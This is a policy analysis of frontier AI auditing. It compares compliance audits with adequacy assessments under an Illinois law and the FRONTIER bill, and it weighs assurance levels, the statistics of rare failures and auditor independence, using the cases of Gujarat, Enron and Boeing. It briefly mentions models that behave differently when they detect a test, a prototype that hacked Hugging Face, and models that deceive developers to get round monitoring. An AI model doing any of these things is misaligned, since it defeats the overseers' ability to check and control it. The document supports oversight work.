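In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what its safety framework promises. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it.

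Suppose a company's framework lets it release a model only if the model completes fewer than half of a set of virology tasks. A compliance auditor would check that staff tested the final version, that it scored below half and that the right executive approved the release. An adequacy assessor would ask whether half is a sensible limit and whether the tasks resemble the work of making a weapon. If the company had set the limit at 95 percent, it could still pass the compliance audit.

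Illinois requires only the compliance audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. That section also covers reports on new models and misleading statements about risk. The auditor could object if a framework left out a required topic, such as the internal use of models. But the law requires developers only to describe their approach to each topic, so an auditor who thought a threshold was dangerously high would have no legal basis for failing the company.

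The law firm Cooley writes that AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". The Illinois text doesn't require this unless a developer's own framework promises a particular level of effectiveness.

The July FRONTIER text would require a similar compliance audit of every large developer and, for the very large ones, an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO. A company with $4 billion of revenue over three years would be exempt from the adequacy assessment regardless of how much it spent on AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises it for setting one public standard and letting competing IVOs improve their methods.

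That flexibility is useful while methods are changing quickly, but the public standard, that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is very loose. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the worst accident its assessor can foresee would kill 1,000 people. US government departments value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the accident would cost about $13 billion. Read literally, the standard would allow the model even if the assessor were certain the accident would happen that year. No sensible IVO would approve it, but it would be relying on its own judgement to refuse, not on the bill's definition. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to close this gap.

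Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the benefits of a high-risk model against its dangers. This is only partly right, because an IVO would check how the largest companies weigh them. But an unfavourable assessment from the IVO would not by itself block a release.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Two auditors can answer the same question with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much of a conclusion rests on evidence and how much on the company's word.

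| Level | What auditors take on trust | What they check | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Nearly everything the company tells them | One system, for a few weeks or months, through an interface, plus some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That their samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | A sample of the company's own tests, which they repeat, plus logs, decision records and staff accounts, over several months | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
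| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models, major decisions and computer use, continuously over several years | Tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Hardware, logs and sites, with unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

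Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are loose. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, but conceded that some other industries would not call it an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. During its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but it studied only the speed of AI research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

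AAL-3 is not yet feasible because nobody has a reliable way to account for everything a developer's computers do, so auditors could not rule out an undisclosed training run. They would also need logs whose origin they could prove and years of access to internal communications about safety. Some of the tools exist only as prototypes. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small systems that customers don't use.

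AAL-4 would add chips that can prove what software they are running, and physical tests that destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. It would probably also need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER bill specifies an assurance level. Illinois gives auditors a right to "materials", while the compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives bill also gives them access to personnel and systems. An Illinois auditor might therefore depend on the company's goodwill for the interviews that AAL-2 requires.

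### One claim at four levels

If a developer claims that "our model weights are protected against theft", the auditor must first make the claim specific enough to check. A checkable version would be that only 40 named employees can copy the weights of the company's main model, and that any large transfer sets off an alarm within a minute.

At AAL-1, the auditors read the security policy, interview the head of security and obtain a signed statement that the controls are in place. They might discover that the policy doesn't mention backup copies. They would learn nothing about theft by testing the model through an interface. They could conclude that the company has a sensible written policy, and that they found no obvious gap in it.

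At AAL-2, the auditors compare the list of 40 people with a sample of access logs, read reports of past incidents and hire security testers to try to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights. These checks could show that 300 people have access, or that the alarm goes to a mailbox nobody reads. But the auditors would miss a copy of the weights that the company had installed in a customer's data centre if the sample didn't include that site.

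At AAL-3, the audit covers every copy of the weights. The auditors watch each place where the company stores or runs them, and should find the copy at the customer's site through their records of computer use. But the auditors rely on the monitoring software, and an insider who could alter it might copy the weights without leaving a trace.

At AAL-4, the auditors use logs that reveal tampering, check the hardware, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to employees who report a theft. They could support the claim even if the company or a foreign intelligence service was trying to deceive them, though not if the attack was of a completely unfamiliar kind.

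Even an AAL-4 audit can't prove that nobody stole the weights before it began. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. The audit mainly supports a conclusion about the company's controls during the period the auditors examined.

The example also shows why an audit of one product can mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public interface well while leaving its training systems exposed. Anyone who stole the weights from those systems could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested. Similarly, an audit of OpenAI's public models in early July 2026 would have revealed little about the research prototype that hacked Hugging Face that month.

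### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name any. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean an established set of rules for auditing financial statements, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes for private companies. The rules explain how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the result, but not how to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The FRONTIER bill refers instead to generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which avoids the accountants' term but is just as vague.

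AI auditors can borrow many procedures from accountants. A financial auditor who can't obtain enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers consider firms with experience in cybersecurity audits or SOC 2, a common type of report on how companies protect data. The law firm expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

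Criteria for judging the company are harder to borrow. Financial auditors have accounting principles, which specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI, and none that were detailed enough.

In a compliance audit, the developer's framework can fill this gap if its promises are specific. An auditor can check a promise that no more than 50 people will have access to the weights, but not a promise of "appropriate" security. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to fail the audit. Auditors could discourage this by listing the promises they found too vague to check.

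This problem came up in Illinois before the law passed. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She was right about the missing standards, but her objection applies more strongly to adequacy assessments, which Illinois doesn't require.

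Several bodies are writing guidance:

- The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It covers evaluators' independence, disclosure of conflicts of interest and freedom to choose their own methods.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, describes its members' practices in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It presents outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".
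- The US standards institute, NIST, outlined a general standard for testing AI in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*. It does not expect the draft to recommend specific methods, and plans to hand it over to the international standards process. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models.
- A network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the EU issued guidance on third-party evaluators in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

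Some questions under discussion are still basic. The AI Security Institute lists contributions from Canada's institute on what information evaluators should share, and from France's on what to test first when money and time are short. Agreeing on an international standard commonly takes about three years, but Illinois's audits begin in 13 months. The first auditors will probably have to combine accountants' procedures with AI evaluators' guidance and explain their choices in the audit report.

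This guidance mostly covers how to run and report tests. A standard for adequacy would also have to state how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision that auditors have no authority to make.

### Testing for rare failures

Even with perfect standards, auditors can't run enough tests to rule out rare failures. Suppose a model fails independently with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is small, this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than one time in 20.

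The table applies this rule to a model with five million uses a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, yet it would fail about 500 times a day in service. If each test cost $1, an auditor would have to spend at least $300,000 on tests to lower the bound to 50 failures a day. Tests of long tasks can cost far more.

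The calculation also assumes that auditors draw their tests at random from real use. But they usually write the tests themselves, often by rewording the same request many times. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 requests in 30 versions each, and all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the auditor has closer to 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 3 percent, which allows up to 150,000 failures a day.

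Real failures are not independent either, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to how many could happen in a single day. People who find a way around a safeguard use it again and tell others. A trick that never appeared in ten million ordinary conversations could appear in thousands the day after someone posts it online. Copies of a model share the same faults, so one misleading web page could cause every copy that reads it to make the same mistake.

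For this reason, auditors also have red teams search for failures. If a red team finds a way to get weapons instructions out of a model, the safeguard has failed, however many other tests it passed. If the red team finds nothing, the auditor learns only that this team couldn't break the safeguard in the time it had. That is useful, especially if the team was skilled, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

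A model's score from a single try at each question can hide how unreliable it is, even on easy questions. Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and each try is independent. Its chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent. If it instead always missed the same 3 percent of questions, it would answer the other 97 percent correctly every time. An auditor who asked each question only once would see about the same score in both cases.

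An auditor testing for a dangerous ability needs to know the model's best performance, because one success may be enough to cause harm. The worst performance matters more when testing a safeguard, and a single run through the tests tends to miss it.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve that problem.

### When findings expire

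Audit results apply only to the system the auditor tested. A developer can change that system's behaviour without changing the model's weights, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or letting it use a new tool. A model that could only answer questions in June may be able to send emails and run code in July. A June audit would still be accurate about the system it covered, but customers would no longer be using that system.

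Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks on things that change faster. Auditors would review slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Automated tools would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the behavior of the public interface.

Each finding would also come with validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for readers to rely on it. The finding about stolen weights might lapse if more than 40 people gained access to the weights, or if the company moved them to a new data centre or changed the alarm system. A finding about a safeguard might apply only to a specific model version, filter settings and set of tools available to the model. When a condition failed, the auditor would mark the finding as out of date until someone had reviewed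 it, so that customers and regulators would know which findings they could still use.

The FRONTIER bill includes part of this system. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid because of new information, new abilities or a material change to the model, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether it is adequate. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification.

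This rule is weak because the seven days start when the IVO reaches its decision, not when the model changes. The bill gives IVOs access on request but doesn't require developers to tell them about every relevant change. A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but a series of smaller changes might never count as substantial. The licensing rules could fix this by requiring developers to notify their IVO whenever a validity condition fails.

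Illinois has no equivalent. Its auditors report once a year, and the developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. If the developer removed a control the following week, the law would not require the auditor to withdraw or update the report. Auditors could still state the conditions under which their findings hold, since the law requires them to describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

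Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should invalidate a finding. If every adjustment to a filter prompted a full review, auditors would have little time for anything else, and developers might put off useful security fixes. It would take less staff time to rerun a fixed set of tests automatically after each change and call in people when the results shifted by more than an agreed amount. This would catch large changes but often miss small ones. If a filter change raised the failure rate from zero to one in 10,000, a rerun of 3,000 tests would miss it about three times in four.

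## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditors

An auditor with good methods and full access still has to be willing to report bad news about a client. Under the usual arrangement, known as "auditee pays", the company chooses its auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor that reports serious failings may lose the next contract, and a reputation for leniency attracts business. This can happen without bribes or threats, because the company can simply hire another firm.

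Illinois and the July FRONTIER text both keep the arrangement in which companies hire their own auditors. The six companies that have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December will do the same.

### A handful of clients

An audit firm with 2,000 clients of equal size loses 0.05 percent of its revenue if one leaves, while a firm that audits only five frontier developers loses 20 percent and may have to dismiss specialists it can't easily replace. Most AI auditors will be closer to the second case. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER bill, as saying that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the forefront of the technology.

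Credit ratings provide some evidence that bias grows with the money at stake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

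Having few auditors could partly offset this. If the law requires an audit and only three firms can do one, a developer can't dismiss them all. Duflo and colleagues accept that audit firms in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but point out that even very concentrated American markets have not produced reliable reports without a regulator.

A frontier developer can also afford to reward an auditor generously. Even the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost only several million dollars a year, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. The developer could pay double, buy other services from the audit firm or offer jobs to the audit team, and any of these could make the auditor more lenient.

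### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

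The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably took none.

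Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four changes:

- Assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, whatever the report said.
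- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

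Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors. The dust figures below are for particles from the plants' boilers.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
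| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the dust limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them. So the improvement can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

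Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

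The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest values, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They can't separate the effects of the four changes, because plants received them together, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the colleges.

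The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations, calls the study the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and repeat checks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes both as part of what the study tested.

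### What AI regulators could borrow

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest change to copy. A regulator could fund the pool with the same kind of levy that pays for its own staff, then pay auditors a fixed rate high enough to cover thorough work. A cheaper but partial fix is to make the developer pay in advance. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to commit to a similar arrangement, so that a company would owe the fee even if it disliked the rating.

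Donations are another way to fund audits. METR has relied largely on them and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors are unlikely to pay for annual audits of every developer indefinitely, and some have investments in AI companies.

Random assignment is harder when only a few firms are competent and some may have a conflict of interest with a particular developer. Auditors also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients. A regulator could randomly choose a firm without a conflict and assign it for three years. The developer couldn't dismiss the auditor during that time, and random selection would prevent it from lobbying officials for a friendly one.

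Repeat checks work best when auditors measure something definite. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model or recount the employees who can copy its weights. Whether a company's safety framework is adequate is a matter of judgement, so a second team can't check it in the same way.

The small number of AI audits is also a problem. With 20 major releases a year, a 20 percent sample contains only four audits. If an auditor falsified 29 percent of its findings and the second team checked one finding from each of the four audits, the team would have a 25 percent chance of finding no false ones. Checking ten findings from each would reduce that chance to about one in a million, if the false findings were scattered at random. The second team should therefore sample many individual findings instead of repeating a few whole audits.

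The accuracy bonus should apply only to measurements of this sort. If auditors earned more when their opinions matched the second team's, they would have a reason to guess what that team would think. A firm that noticed a danger everyone else had missed could lose money for reporting it.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

American accounting took a different course. It kept auditee pays, added restrictions and created a regulator for the auditors.

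Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

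Enron provided only about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it, but the Houston partners who ran the account had much more at stake. An audit firm with many clients can still lose its independence if the people who depend on one client can overrule the firm's experts.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people. Its collapse left four large accounting firms and gave the authorities good reason to hesitate before destroying another. They would have even more reason if there were only three AI auditors.

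The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

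The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Experience in Gujarat suggests that this change would not have been enough. The state already made plants change auditors after three years, but false reports were still common because each new auditor also wanted to please its clients.

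### How the accounting oversight board works

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, which lets it pay more than the civil service. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States.

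The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the auditors' working papers and question the team. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It withholds criticisms of a firm's general quality controls for a year, and never publishes them if the firm fixes the problems in that time.

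The board can punish violations by imposing fines, barring individuals from auditing or cancelling a firm's registration. It imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm in 2024 after hundreds of staff cheated in training exams and the firm misled investigators. The law keeps contested disciplinary cases secret until they are over, so investors may rely on a firm for years without knowing that it faces charges. A law on AI auditors could leave out that secrecy rule.

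Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, and a company's share depends on its market value. So audited companies pay for the inspectors as well as the auditors, but they have no say in who the inspectors are or what the inspectors examine. The budget was about $400 million for 2025 and $362 million for 2026.

In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39 percent of the audits it examined, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the rate was 20 percent, down from 26 percent. Inspectors pick difficult audits, so these rates don't apply to all audits, and a client's accounts may be correct even when the audit is poor. But after two decades of inspections, serious faults remain common even at the largest firms.

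Other research suggests that inspections do some good. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

Inspections work poorly if auditors can prepare for them. Between 2015 and 2017, board employees leaked to KPMG lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the papers for those audits. One of the people involved had left the board for a job at KPMG, and another was hoping for one. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating in training exams.

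The board's political position has weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate dropped the clause because it broke the rules for budget bills. That July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the commission's chairman. In January 2026 the commission named three new board members and a new chair, who had been a partner at the accounting firm EY. A levy gave the board a steady income but did not protect its leaders' jobs or prevent the attempt to abolish it.

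### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. When it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve work on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the result and did not tell the agency. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

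These employees had to protect the public while working for a company that wanted to deliver its aircraft on time. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking over all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A 2020 law kept the system but limited delegation for new, safety-critical features and required the agency to approve each company representative.

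Developers already run most of the tests on their own models, and a regulator with about 75 staff could not repeat them all, so it would have to accept many routine results. It should still examine new safeguards itself, especially those meant to prevent a catastrophe, and re-examine them whenever the developer changes them. Developers' employees who do checks for the regulator also need a way to contact officials without going through their managers.

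### Rewarding auditors who prevent violations

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find, to offset their wish to please clients, could backfire.

In the model, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies tend to copy whichever strategies are earning the most. Auditors choose between good tests, which cost more than they bring in as fees, and poor tests, which never find anything. Companies see which tests their auditor uses before they decide whether to take risks. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when their auditor uses good tests.

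Paying auditors for each violation they find gives them less reason to test well once good tests deter violations. Suppose good tests cost $1 million a year more than poor ones, and the government pays $3 million for each violation an auditor finds. If a company breaks the rules every other year and a good auditor always notices, the auditor earns an average of $1.5 million a year in rewards, which more than covers the extra cost. But if the company sees that the tests are good and cuts its violations to one every ten years, the average reward falls to $300,000 and the auditor loses $700,000 a year. The auditor then goes back to poor tests, and the company starts breaking the rules more often again.

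Bova recommends that the government reward auditors unless it finds evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, a good auditor keeps $2 million after costs even if its client behaves perfectly. If a poor auditor's client breaks the rules every year and the government discovers this with probability *q*, the auditor can expect 3(1 − *q*) million dollars a year. Good tests pay better when *q* is more than one-third, or in general when *q* times the reward exceeds the extra cost of good tests. If the government checked only one audit in five, as often as the repeat checks in Gujarat, the reward would have to be more than $5 million, even if the checks never missed a violation.

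The advice therefore depends on a government that can find what auditors miss, as Bova acknowledges. In the model, rewarding auditors also helps less when there are about ten AI companies instead of 50, and the United States probably has fewer than ten frontier developers. When the risks are low, good auditors can slow down harmless work. The model is still a useful warning against bounties, because frontier developers can easily judge how good their auditors are.

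### Licences, assignment and oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. Competition should encourage private regulators to invent cheaper and better methods, but companies may prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results and withdrawing licences.

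The July FRONTIER text takes a similar approach to its licensed assessors, the IVOs. They must disclose who funds them, and the Under Secretary will have to explain in the conflict-of-interest rules how an organisation can be independent of an industry that pays all its fees. An IVO must also send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which is useful because it prevents the developer from holding back a bad report.

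For the separate compliance audit, the U.S. House of Representatives text bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But a dissatisfied developer could hire a different auditor the following year. The text also doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest, so a firm with Andersen's mix of business might still qualify. Illinois also has rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, but the developer still selects the auditor.

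The bill's main penalty for a poor IVO is close to what Bova recommends. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. To find such cases, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the bill sets no schedule for these checks, and an office with few staff might order them only after something had gone wrong, so the licensing rules should require some at random.

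An IVO faces few penalties other than losing its licence. Victims of a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. There is a case for some immunity, because a single disaster could bankrupt any auditor and the risk might keep good firms out of the market. But if only three IVOs existed, revoking one licence would remove a third of the market, so officials might be reluctant to do it. Moderate fines would give them a penalty they would be more willing to use.

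The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the IVO market, including the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new entrants and threats to their independence from the AI industry. An outside review is valuable because the office that licensed an IVO may be reluctant to admit that it chose badly. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be no licensed IVOs to study.

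Brundage and colleagues want stronger protection, including standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality.

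The body that checks AI auditors would need to be smaller than the accounting board, which spreads its costs across thousands of listed companies. A separate body overseeing perhaps five AI audit firms would spend much of its money on management and legal advice. A small unit inside the regulator would be cheaper, but it would need to report separately from the officials who grant licences.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER bill goes furthest, because the government would assign evaluators to developers. This would remove the strongest incentive for leniency, since a company could no longer reward an evaluator by hiring it again. But officials could abuse this new power by sending a harsh evaluator to a company they disliked or a mild one to a political ally, so the assignment should follow a published random procedure. The government should also set the fee, because a company that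 can't choose its evaluator could still offer it a generous payment.

### Finding enough independent people

Strict independence rules could exclude many of the few people qualified to audit a frontier developer. Most of those who know how to train and attack large models learned at an AI company, and many still own shares in one. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. A rule that barred anyone with recent industry experience would leave auditors who could not recognise a misleading test result.

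This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but not against rules aimed at particular conflicts. An auditor could sell shares in AI companies or put them in a trust that someone else controls. Former employees could wait two years before auditing their old company. They could audit other companies in the meantime, but would have to disclose the connection because they might be tempted to treat a rival harshly. Future jobs deserve more attention than past ones, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient. The KPMG leak showed that the prospect of a job can corrupt inspectors too.

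The results from Gujarat support this approach. The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant did not choose or pay them and someone might repeat their measurements. A regulator that controlled selection and payment could therefore be more flexible about auditors' backgrounds than one that left both to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia where no single organisation has enough expertise. The FRONTIER bill allows IVOs to subcontract but applies the same conflict rules to subcontractors, so an IVO could not use a subcontractor to bring in a specialist whom those rules exclude. The Under Secretary could instead let such a specialist advise on a narrow technical question, with a published explanation and no vote on the conclusion.

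The supply of auditors will also depend on the terms of the work. Few people will leave a well-paid job for an audit firm that could lose a fifth of its income next year, but a three-year assignment with a guaranteed fee would let firms hire and train staff in advance. Cooling-off periods would raise the fee needed, because engineers who have to turn down developers' offers for a year or two after leaving an audit firm will want higher pay to compensate.

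## Learning of violations between audits

If something goes wrong at a random point between two yearly audits, an auditor will arrive six months later on average. Until then, the regulator depends on the developer, one of its employees or an outsider such as a victim to report the problem. Reporting laws focus on how quickly a developer must report an incident once it knows of it. But in several of the incidents that came to light in 2026, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the problem.

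### What developers must report

Illinois recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
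- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

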